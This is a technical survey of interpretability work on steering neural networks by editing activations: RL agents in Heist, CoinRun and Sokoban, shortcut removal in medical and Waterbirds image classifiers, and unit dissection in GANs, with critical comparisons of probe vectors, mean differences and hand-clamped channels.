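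On this account, a positive offset makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. An offset of 4.8 is about two fifths of that channel's increase, which is plausible for skipping a key. The conv2a results also fit, since the larger offset favoured the gem, which comes after the red key. But a negative offset in conv4a should make the game look earlier still, and the agent went for the red key instead of the blue one. The student has no firm explanation for this.

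The green result may also have a simpler explanation. If the offset only stopped the agent from detecting the blue key, an agent that prefers blue, then green, would go to the green key. Removing the blue key from the maze and applying the same offset could separate the two explanations. The agent should still choose green if the offset hides the blue key, but should choose red if the offset moves the agent on by one stage.

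In a more direct test, the student clamped the activations in three of the cross's four arms to zero. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unclamped arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever was in them. The edit therefore acts on places rather than objects, so making the agent fetch the green key requires knowing where the key is.

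The student then removed channels from the clamp one by one to see how few were needed. Thirteen of the 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of a clamped region every time, and removing one more could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

Clamping to zero is the better causal evidence because zero is an ordinary value for these channels. But it doesn't show that the negative activations carry the signal, since the clamp also erases any positive ones in the region. The design by Hilton and colleagues sets negative values to zero after each layer except the last. If the Heist network does this before conv4a's output reaches the next layer, −12 and 0 have the same effect on later layers, and the clamp can only work by erasing positive activations.

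The student also clamped single channels at a single location, much as Mini and colleagues did with channel 55. This could draw the agent towards an object, and different values in the same channel drew it to different objects. Most of the successful values were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so we learn more from them about what the network can be made to do than about how it normally picks a target. Most of the results come from one saved copy of the network. The negative regions also appeared in copies from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed between copies.

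Shared channels might just be mixtures of several distinct signals. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so the student trained five on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels. The features behaved like the channels, and a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects depending on its value. This is only weak evidence for the shared code, because the autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly and, with 128 features for 32 channels, could have done so by copying each channel's positive and negative parts.

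### What a probe with 99.3% accuracy missed

The student trained linear probes to read two things from each layer, the current target and the direction in which to move:

| Probe reads | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

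The student takes this to mean that the network identifies its target in the convolutional layers and works out a route in the fully connected ones. The 99.3% result shows that a weighted sum of conv3a's activations is enough to identify the target, but not how the network stores it. For example, two channels could encode blue as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), or blue as (1, 1) and green as (2, 2). A linear probe would separate the colours perfectly in both cases, but only the first encoding has a channel for each colour. The probes showed only which layers and channels responded to which objects. The student noticed the shifting levels later, by plotting simple averages over time.

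A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information as a goal. In normal play, the keys still in the maze determine the next target, so a probe can score well by detecting whether the blue key is in the picture. Finding goal information also doesn't mean that the goal can be changed. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for goal information in another small game agent and tried to redirect the agent, but failed to retarget any goal-directed reasoning and found only reflexes that could be partly retargeted.

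The low scores may also be misleading. Five individual channels in conv1a identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did the same for red keys and three for the gem. A probe that reads the whole layer could rely on those channels alone, so its 20% score seems to reflect a failure of training rather than a lack of information. The 21.1% score for direction at fc3 is similarly suspicious, because the student describes fc3 as the layer where the network produces its action probabilities.

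### Blinding an agent to one kind of obstacle

Six years earlier, Hilton and colleagues edited a game agent by hand and measured the side effects more carefully. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past stationary buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The network chooses actions and also estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level.

They used that estimate to find features in the third convolutional layer. Write F(a) for the estimate as a function of the layer's activations a. The contribution of activation j is

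cⱼ = aⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aⱼ(ta) dt

The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up the change in F due to activation j. The contributions of all the activations sum to F(a) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues computed these contributions for a few thousand frames, then used non-negative matrix factorization, a standard compression method, to find a few combinations of channels that accounted for most of the contributions. They named each combination after looking at the parts of the images that activated it most. One responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left.

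To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they removed that direction from what the next layer receives:

a → a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) v

They built this into the next layer's weights, but the effect is the same as editing the activations on their way in. Each v consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit came close to clamping that channel to zero everywhere. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

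| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no detectable effect on other failures. Hilton and colleagues say neither edit had a detectable effect on failures it didn't target, but the enemy edit also raised failures from right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, far more than chance would explain. They point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. If so, the extra failures are part of the intended effect. The failure counts aren't enough to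 tell whether this happened, and they also leave out cases where the agent hesitates or jumps for no reason but still reaches the coin.

The last row is a control in which the buzzsaws were made invisible. This raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points. The edit raised them by 12.39 points, about 39% of that effect, and repeating the procedure could raise this share only to about 50% without harming other abilities. Removing one channel specifically impaired buzzsaw detection but did not eliminate it, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, just as the maze agent seemed to have other ways of seeking cheese.

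This kind of edit also depends on finding channels that a person can interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged on average 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The judgments were subjective, but the gap is large. Even an interpretable feature can respond to more than one thing. The coin feature also responded to a square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's horizontal speed, so erasing the feature everywhere might affect how the agent estimates its own movement.

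### Which edit suits which encoding

After studying image and language models, Cammarata, who devised the CoinRun editing method, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. If that is right, hand-designed edits should be possible in many more networks. But a legible unit is not necessarily specific to one object. Researchers can learn to read the Heist channels, yet clamping one still affects every target that shares it.

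When an object has its own channel, as buzzsaws do in the CoinRun agent, clamping that channel is a natural choice. A difference vector from frames with and without a buzzsaw should pick out much the same channel, and perhaps some channels that the hand-designed edit missed, though Hilton and colleagues didn't try one.

When colors are encoded as different levels along one direction, a larger steering coefficient doesn't simply strengthen the effect. If blue, green and red are at levels 1, 2 and 3, adding the green-minus-blue difference once turns blue into green, but adding it twice turns blue into red. A probe vector has the same problem, because green lies between the other two colors and no direction corresponds to "more green". The edit must have the right size as well as the right direction, which may be why the Heist offsets needed a sweep.

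The encoding can also change between layers. Heist's first layer has separate detectors for keys and the gem, and the shared levels appear only in later layers. Clamping the blue-key detectors in conv1a would be the closest match to the CoinRun edit. Comparing that edit with a difference vector and the uniform offset in the same cross maze would show how much the choice of edit depends on the encoding.

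## A Sokoban agent: probe vectors and channels edited by hand

There are results for both probe vectors and hand-edited channels in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and some of these results come from the same network. None of the maze, Heist and CoinRun studies steered an agent with probe vectors.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent, DRC(3,3), has three convolutional layers with memory and runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, whose squares correspond to squares of the board. Unlike the maze agent, it carries activations from one move to the next, so a route it has worked out can stay in memory while it acts. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

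### Changing the plan one square at a time

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board. The agent probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the box probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe outputs one of the four directions or "never", using only the 32 activations at that square in one layer.

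In the second layer, the box probe's F1 scores for the four directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A probe given only the contents of the square on the board scored 0.31 for one direction and zero for the other three. Adding neighbouring squares to the probes' input helped little, so the network seems to store each part of a route at the square it concerns.

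To steer the agent, the team added the probe's weight vector for a class k to the activations g at square (x, y):

g(x, y) → g(x, y) + wₖ

They designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit added the "never" vector to every square of the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. An edit succeeded only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level, which ruled out edits that just stopped the agent from working.

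At the third layer, the edit succeeded in 98.8% of the path levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar length.

The five random probes behind the 27.8% average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in roughly 70% of the levels. A random vector can apparently deter the agent from the short path, which may be enough to succeed in these levels. The results without the "never" vectors fit this explanation, because removing them lowered the success rate much more in the path levels than in the box levels. The 80.6% success rate in the box levels is therefore better evidence that the probe had found the right directions, even though it is lower than the rate in the path levels.

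A probe's accuracy at a layer was a poor predictor of how well its vector steered the agent there. The box probe was more accurate at the second layer than at the third, where its F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.88, but the edit worked less well at the second layer, succeeding in only 72.7% of the box levels. Edits at the third layer may work better because it is the last one before the output, so the rest of the network is less likely to undo them.

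Bush and colleagues also varied the steering coefficient, and the success rate fell when the coefficient was too low or too high. Editing more squares of the long way raised the success rate at low coefficients and lowered it at high ones.

In a further 200 levels, the vectors made the agent play better. The agent starts next to a box at the mouth of a corridor and normally pushes it into the entrance, which blocks the way to another box. Unaided, the agent solved none of these levels, but it solved some with a vector for stepping into the corridor or one for pushing the box aside. The results again depended on the layer. At the second layer, the stepping vector was highly successful, while the box vector did no better than a random one. At the third layer, the box vector did much better than the stepping vector.

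### A push that depends on what is already there

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues objected that most of these handmade levels need little long-term planning. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested similar probes on hard levels from Boxoban, a standard set of Sokoban levels.

They also changed the edit. Adding wₖ always raises the probe's score for class k, wₖ · g, by ‖wₖ‖², whatever the activations were before. This may be too little where the network strongly favours another direction, and needlessly much where it already favours the intended one. Their edit makes the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α:

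h → h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

where h is the activation vector and p is the probe's weight vector for the intended direction. For boxes, the best α was 30. If the score for "up" is 12, the edit raises it by 18, and if the score is already 35, the edit leaves it alone. The team also set the scores of the other classes to zero. This is partly like adding a vector and partly like clamping, except that it fixes what the probe reads instead of a single activation. They report that they needed this more precise edit to see effects on the hard levels.

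For each move, they tried to make the agent take each of the three other directions. Averaged over all attempts, the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time and the agent probe 7.1%. They also calculated a best-case score, counting a move as a success if at least one of the three attempts worked without an obvious deadlock. The box probe scored 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%.

The best-case score suits the study's purpose, which was to test whether the network uses the plan that the probe reads. Some alternatives would jam a box against a wall, and the agent often avoids these despite the edit. But the average score matters more for controlling the agent, since an edit that can only send the box up is no use if the box should go left.

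### Channels that hold the route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network by eye, much as Mini and colleagues had done with the maze agent. They found 20 channels that each track future box movements in one direction. A strong activation at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it in that channel's direction. Another 10 channels do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight pick out the next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

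Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network store two different pushes at the same square when two boxes will pass through it at different times.

Editing these channels requires knowing their shifts and signs as well as their names. Many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some represent a push with a negative activation. The team estimated each channel's shift by trying every possible shift and keeping the one that best fitted the channel's activations.

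Each direction has its own channels, so this network suits hand-designed edits better than the Heist agent, which used the same channels for every object. The 2024 study had already found a sign of this separation in the last layer, where a single channel predicted whether the next move would be to the right with an F1 of 91.7%. A probe that read every channel scored 92.2%, and a sparse autoencoder feature scored 85.8%.

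To test their labels, the team took 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels and edited the channels so that the agent would take a different action. They set the results beside the probes' scores:

| Edited part of the network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
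| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

### Do hand-edited channels beat the probes?

The comparison should leave out the next-action channels. The network's output layer reads the chosen move from them, so editing them is close to overwriting the action. The scores near 99% confirm that the team labelled these channels correctly, but a network with no plan could produce the same scores.

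For boxes, the hand-designed edit leads by only 3.8 points. The two probe scores match the best-case scores from 2024 down to the margins of error, so the team probably copied them instead of running the probes again. The 2024 scores come from hard levels, while the 2025 study uses medium ones unless otherwise stated, and that difference could easily account for the 3.8-point lead.

The lead of 32.5 points for agent movements is harder to dismiss. A badly chosen strength is an unlikely cause, because the 2024 team had already searched for the best α. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as one would expect of a vector trained to read rather than to steer. This is plausible but untested. One could test this by setting the probe's weights on all channels outside the labelled group to zero and repeating the edit. If they are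 right, the score should rise towards 53.2%.

Neither of the two studies by Taufeeque's group reports a control with random vectors, and the best-case measure needs one. If an edit broke the agent so that it moved at random, it would take any particular one of the four actions 25% of the time. Over three independent attempts with different targets, it would hit at least one target in 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of cases. If the 2025 scores also count any alternative that worked, as the comparison with the best-case scores suggests, then 86.3% is well above that level, but the 53.2% for agent movements is slightly below it. There is no sign that the edits broke the agent, but the score for agent movements doesn't rule it out.

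Whether the agent's or the boxes' movements are easier to steer depends on the test. Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent probe than with the box probe, while the 2024 study found the reverse by a wide margin. The levels may explain the difference. In the path levels, the agent first has to walk to the boxes, and only its own route matters until it gets there. In ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and while pushing it follows the plan for the box. The 2025 study gives the same reason for the low score of the agent-movement channels, which affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing anything. The team didn't separate pushing moves from other moves, so the 53.2% average includes moves that the edit couldn't affect.

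The 80.6% for boxes in the handmade levels also shouldn't be compared with the 86.3% for box channels. The 80.6% comes from a separately trained network with about an eighth of the training. To succeed in that test, the agent had to complete a whole route under repeated edits, while one changed action was enough in the box-channel test.

None of the three studies tried a mean-difference vector. The simplest would be the average activations at squares off which the agent will push a box to the right, minus the average at squares where it never will. The two groups of squares also differ in other ways, such as how close they are to a box. Bush and colleagues built levels that could provide better-matched pairs. In these levels, a wall appears or disappears partway through, and the agent often changes its route in response. The same level with and without the wall would give two plans for nearly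 the same board.

### What happens after the edit

In the 2024 study, a high α could make the agent act at random. When the team stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps, and on the fifth the agent switched to a simpler route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect this happens because they edited only one square at a time, which left the old plan in place everywhere else.

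An experiment from 2025 supports that suspicion. Before the first move, the team wrote two partial routes for a box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When the team instead left the longer route three squares short, the agent took the shorter one. The network seems to settle on whichever route connects first, and usually picks short routes only because they connect sooner. Unlike the probe edits, this edit didn't have to be repeated, presumably because it supplied nearly the whole route. The experiment is the closest hand-designed counterpart to Bush and colleagues' box levels, but it covers only one level.

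The team made another edit after working out how the network abandons a bad route. Obstacles produce negative activations in the path channels, and these spread back along the route and erase it. If that is right, making the negative value at an obstacle positive should preserve the bad route. In one example, the edited network planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

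Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 study reports how often the steered agent went on to solve the level, so it is less clear how much the edits harm its play in general. The nearest evidence is an ablation in which the team erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing this memory in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more path channels, but doing the same to 37 path channels picked at random still lowered the rate by 41.3%. So the path channels hold most of what the agent needs to remember, and a careless edit there could do real harm to its play. The 10.5% drop also means that the other channels contribute, perhaps including some of the 21 that nobody could label.

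### Other networks and larger boards

The team looked for the same structure in four more networks that they had trained independently. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels in each that predicted future moves, compared with 38 in the original network. It also found similar weights for extending routes. On the original network, the method's labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels imperfectly, with an F1 of 73.7%. The team didn't repeat the edits on the four additional networks, so the success rates come from only one network.

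The labels also helped with boards much larger than the 10 × 10 training boards (outer walls included). The network extends a route by copying activation from one square to the next, and the activation fades over long distances. To counter this, the team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant. They also had to replace the output layer, which only accepts the original board size, with a small probe that reads the next action.

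With a factor of 1.2, the agent solved a 40 × 40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 × 20, and zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 instead of 15 × 15. The study's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 board as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that board, with activations changing erratically at every step. This edit changes weights rather than activations, so it provides little evidence about which steering vector is best. But like a steering coefficient, the factor has only a narrow range between too weak and too strong.

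## Image classifiers: removing a learned shortcut

The Sokoban studies do not show whether a mean difference would have steered better than the probe's weights. Work on image classifiers comes closer to answering this, because researchers have computed both vectors for the same artifacts and used each for the same repair.

The methods in this section try to remove a shortcut that an image classifier has learned. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a large public collection of skin photographs, colourful plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles. A network trained on the collection can learn to count a plaster as evidence against cancer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists similar cases, including a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in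 the corner of the photograph. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the shortcut raises the test score too and can easily go unnoticed. Retraining on cleaned-up data takes a lot of computation and needs the full training set. The methods here instead alter activations or briefly fine-tune the network, ideally without changing its accuracy on clean images, which lack the plaster, tag or other artifact.

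### Concept activation vectors and projection

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a probe vector trained on images with and without a concept. It was originally used to measure whether a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for a class.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used such vectors for repair. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) One version of their method, class artifact compensation, projects out the artifact's direction much as the CoinRun edit did with a feature's, but resets the coordinate to its average on clean images instead of to zero:

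a(x) → a(x) − v [v · (a(x) − z)]

where v is the concept vector scaled to length 1 and z is the average activation on clean images. In effect, the edit clamps a direction instead of a single activation.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2). Projection moves a photograph with a plaster from (4, 3) to (1, 3). It moves a clean photograph of pale skin from (2.5, 3) to the same point, so if the first coordinate also carried information about skin tone, the later layers no longer receive it. Projection is therefore harmless to clean images only if they don't vary along v.

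The accuracy of v determines how much of the artifact disappears. If c is the cosine between v and the shift that the artifact causes in an image's activations, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the shift's length remains. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 60% of it, and a cosine of 0.1 leaves more than 99%.

### Classifier weights against the mean difference

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues proposed replacing the classifier's weights with what they call a pattern-based CAV:

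v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others. If a share p of the images has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻) and the variance is p(1 − p), so v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The pattern-based CAV is therefore exactly the mean-difference vector.

The experiments used three datasets in which the concept was controlled. In ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, a timestamp was printed on 1% of the melanoma photographs. In a bone-age dataset of 12,611 images, 20% of the hand X-rays for one of five age groups were brightened. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. Three convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, were trained on each dataset.

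They scored a vector's alignment as its average cosine with the true change hᵢ that adding the concept makes to the activations of each image i:

alignment = (1/n) Σ cos(v, hᵢ)

Rescaling the activations first reduced the mean difference's lead over the classifier weights but did not eliminate it. This measure favours the mean difference, because the average of the hᵢ is usually close to the direction with the best possible score. Measuring how well each vector removes a shortcut is a more independent test.

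For that test they used a penalty introduced in *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned each network for ten epochs with the term [∇F(a) · v]² added to its training loss, where F is the network's output as a function of the activations a. The term is large when a small step along v would change the output, so training makes the output less sensitive to that direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights rather than the activations, so this tests the vectors more than it tests steering. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each vector.

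They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on biased ones, the same images with the artifact added to all of them:

| Network and artifact | Test images | Uncorrected | Logistic probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | clean | 78% | 72% | 78% |
| | biased | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| VGG16, timestamp | clean | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| | biased | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet18, brightness | clean | 76% | 73% | 75% |
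| | biased | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | clean | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| | biased | 54% | 60% | 73% |

The standard errors are about one point. For VGG16, the mean difference was clearly the better choice, and with the brightness artifact it did not reduce accuracy on clean images. For the timestamp in ResNet18, it repaired much more but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The probe's smaller loss there is little reason to prefer it, because a vector that mostly misses the artifact will also have little effect on clean images. The brightness artifact in ResNet18 is an exception, where the probe gained seven points more than the mean difference on biased images and did two points worse on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other relevant signals were correlated with the artifact's direction.

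In EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference raised accuracy on biased images from 46% to 61% for brightness and from 55% to 61% for the timestamp, while accuracy on clean images fell by five points and one point, respectively. The results for real plasters were weaker. The mean difference raised VGG16's accuracy on biased images from 75% to 79%, compared with 78% for the logistic probe, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by three points on both clean and biased images. Plasters had reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by only five points, so there was little to recover.

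### What matched pairs add

A classifier's training data rarely contains the same mole with and without a plaster. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured how much such pairs help. They made 1,000 pairs per artifact, cutting plasters, skin markers and light reflections out of real photographs and pasting them onto clean ones, and adding a green box to FunnyBirds scenes. They computed both kinds of vector from these pairs, and again from ordinary images that happened to have or lack the artifact. The alignments for ResNet18 were:

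| Artifact | Mean difference, pairs | Mean difference, unpaired | Classifier, pairs | Classifier, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reflection | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Plaster | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Skin marker | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Pairs improved the mean difference in all 12 combinations of three networks and four artifacts. The mean difference beat the classifier in all 12 cases with pairs, but in only nine without them. The three losses were all in EfficientNet-B0 on skin photographs, where the unpaired mean difference had cosines slightly below zero for plasters and skin markers. The unpaired vectors may have picked up other differences between the photographs, such as a higher share of harmless moles among those with plasters. Some of the advantage of pairs may be artificial, because the pairs and the true change both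 came from pasted artifacts.

Even the best of these vectors only roughly fits individual images. By the formula for what remains after projection, a cosine of 0.82 leaves about 57% of the green box's effect, and 0.41 leaves about 91% of a plaster's. The later layers may not use what remains, but if they do, that would explain why Bareeva and colleagues found that removing one direction isn't always enough.

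### What projection does to clean images

Bareeva and colleagues then projected out the directions for plasters, skin markers and reflections together, using the vectors from pairs. They compared this with a conditional version that intervenes only when it seems necessary, such as when the network has predicted a class linked to the artifact or when a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations. The conditional version can therefore use each kind of vector for what it does well, with the classifier's weights used to detect the artifact and the mean difference used to remove it.

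They tested on clean photographs and on a set where every photograph had a reflection pasted in:

| Network | Test images | Uncorrected | Always project | Class condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| | reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| | reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
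| EfficientNet-B0 | clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| | reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Constant projection lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. Accuracy understates the damage to EfficientNet-B0, which had an accuracy of 51.5% but an F1 score of only 8.5%. If F1 is averaged over the classes, a network would get the same F1 score by giving every image the most common of the eight labels.

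The vectors came from matched pairs, so careless estimation can't be the whole explanation. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches also had high values along the reflection vector, and those features may matter for diagnosis. Removing more directions makes the problem worse. In a FunnyBirds test with ten artifacts, projecting out all ten directions reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%.

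Conditional projection therefore damages clean images least, by at most 0.9 points with both conditions, but it needs a reliable signal for when to intervene. With both conditions, VGG16 regained only 7 points on images with reflections, compared with 37 under constant projection. The class condition alone did much better, so the detector probably missed many of the pasted reflections. If nearly every image will contain the artifact, constant projection can be the better choice, as it was for VGG16.

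*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the concept vectors first, bringing them closer to right angles with one another. In its example, the original timestamp vector also responded to a box that often appeared with the timestamp, while the adjusted one responded only to the timestamp. This can protect only concepts that have a vector.

Delzer and Bender tested projection independently on a ResNet-18, usually with only 800 training images. In eight of their nine dataset versions, the shortcut held for 98% of the images in at least one class. They fine-tuned the later layers after projecting, and scored each method by its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Projection improved this score on all nine versions, by 10.6 points on average. The fine-tuning penalty raised it by 14.3 points on average but slightly lowered it on one version. Both methods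 gained only 0.9 to 2.4 points when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, perhaps because gender affects too many visible features for one direction to capture.

The best method in their test, with an average gain of 19.4 points, used counterfactual images as training data. It alters each image until the network's answer changes, keeps the altered images whose correct answer is unchanged according to a teacher, and fine-tunes the network on them. The teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no teacher, but they needed labels for the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with ones from an automated analysis, the penalty's results sometimes changed by more than ten points.

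### Switching off units by hand

The manual alternative is to look at the images that activate each unit most, decide which units respond to the artifact, and set those to zero. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) did this for a skin-lesion network, removing 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because they responded to red skin, plasters or rulers. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, with melanoma accuracy going from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining the network instead also raised clean accuracy slightly. The edit beats every projection on clean accuracy, but it mostly failed at its purpose, because the pruned network remained highly sensitive to the artifacts when the researchers inserted them into clean images.

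One likely reason is that information about an artifact is spread over several units. Pahde and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they ranked images by how strongly they activated the best single unit for an artifact, and again by their position along a concept vector. The concept-vector ranking generally identified the affected images better.

A unit's label is also weak evidence of whether the network uses it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a ResNet-50 satellite image classifier in which 41.65% of the units in one layer were labelled "fishing". Removing all of them changed neither the overall accuracy of 95.26% nor the accuracy on any of the ten classes. Fewer units were labelled "pink" or "purple", but removing them had a much greater effect. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024),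 people mark units as relevant or irrelevant, the irrelevant ones are removed, and the last layer is then fine-tuned. The fine-tuning may reduce any remaining reliance on the shortcut.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, with attention heads that each add to a running sum. Several studies edit them on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks trained on it tend to classify the bird by its background, so they do badly when a waterbird is shown on land.

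*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) zeroed the direct contributions of heads that seemed to encode the background. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) picked ten components associated with location but not with the bird, and fixed each at its average value over the dataset. Accuracy on the worst group rose significantly in every model, and so did the average over groups. Unlike with the skin photographs, the edit could remove background information from these images without removing much information about the bird.

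*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) removed a single graffiti feature that a network had been using to recognise freight cars, with minimal loss of overall accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tested an automatic method on Waterbirds that traces which features affect the prediction in images with land and water backgrounds. The method achieved better accuracy than removing concepts that a person had picked from their names, such as "bamboo" and "forest". This fits the result for the "fishing" units, since tracing effects on the output would pass over units that the network ignores.

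*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises a different problem with choosing heads by hand. A person reading the heads' labels often can't tell which ones represent the background and which represent its association with a kind of bird. Switching off the heads that represent the background makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds, when the aim was only to stop it from using them to identify birds.

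## Image generators: single channels, classifier boundaries and prompt differences

An edit to an image classifier changes only its output labels and scores. An image generator outputs a whole picture, so researchers can compare the pictures before and after an edit and measure any unintended changes.

Most of this research covers two kinds of image model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the other is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the image network uses these vectors at every step. Researchers developed the basic edits on GANs between 2018 and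 2020, before diffusion models became standard.

### Units that draw trees, doors and artifacts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for channels that draw particular objects in GANs trained on pictures of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. They call each channel a unit. To label one, they enlarged its grid to the size of the image and kept the squares above a threshold. They then compared this region with the pixels that a separate network had labelled as, for example, "tree":

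IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. The team accepted labels with an IoU as low as 0.05, but the labels were mostly accurate when people checked them. In one layer of a living room generator, people agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method labelled 154 of these, and most raters accepted its label for 149.

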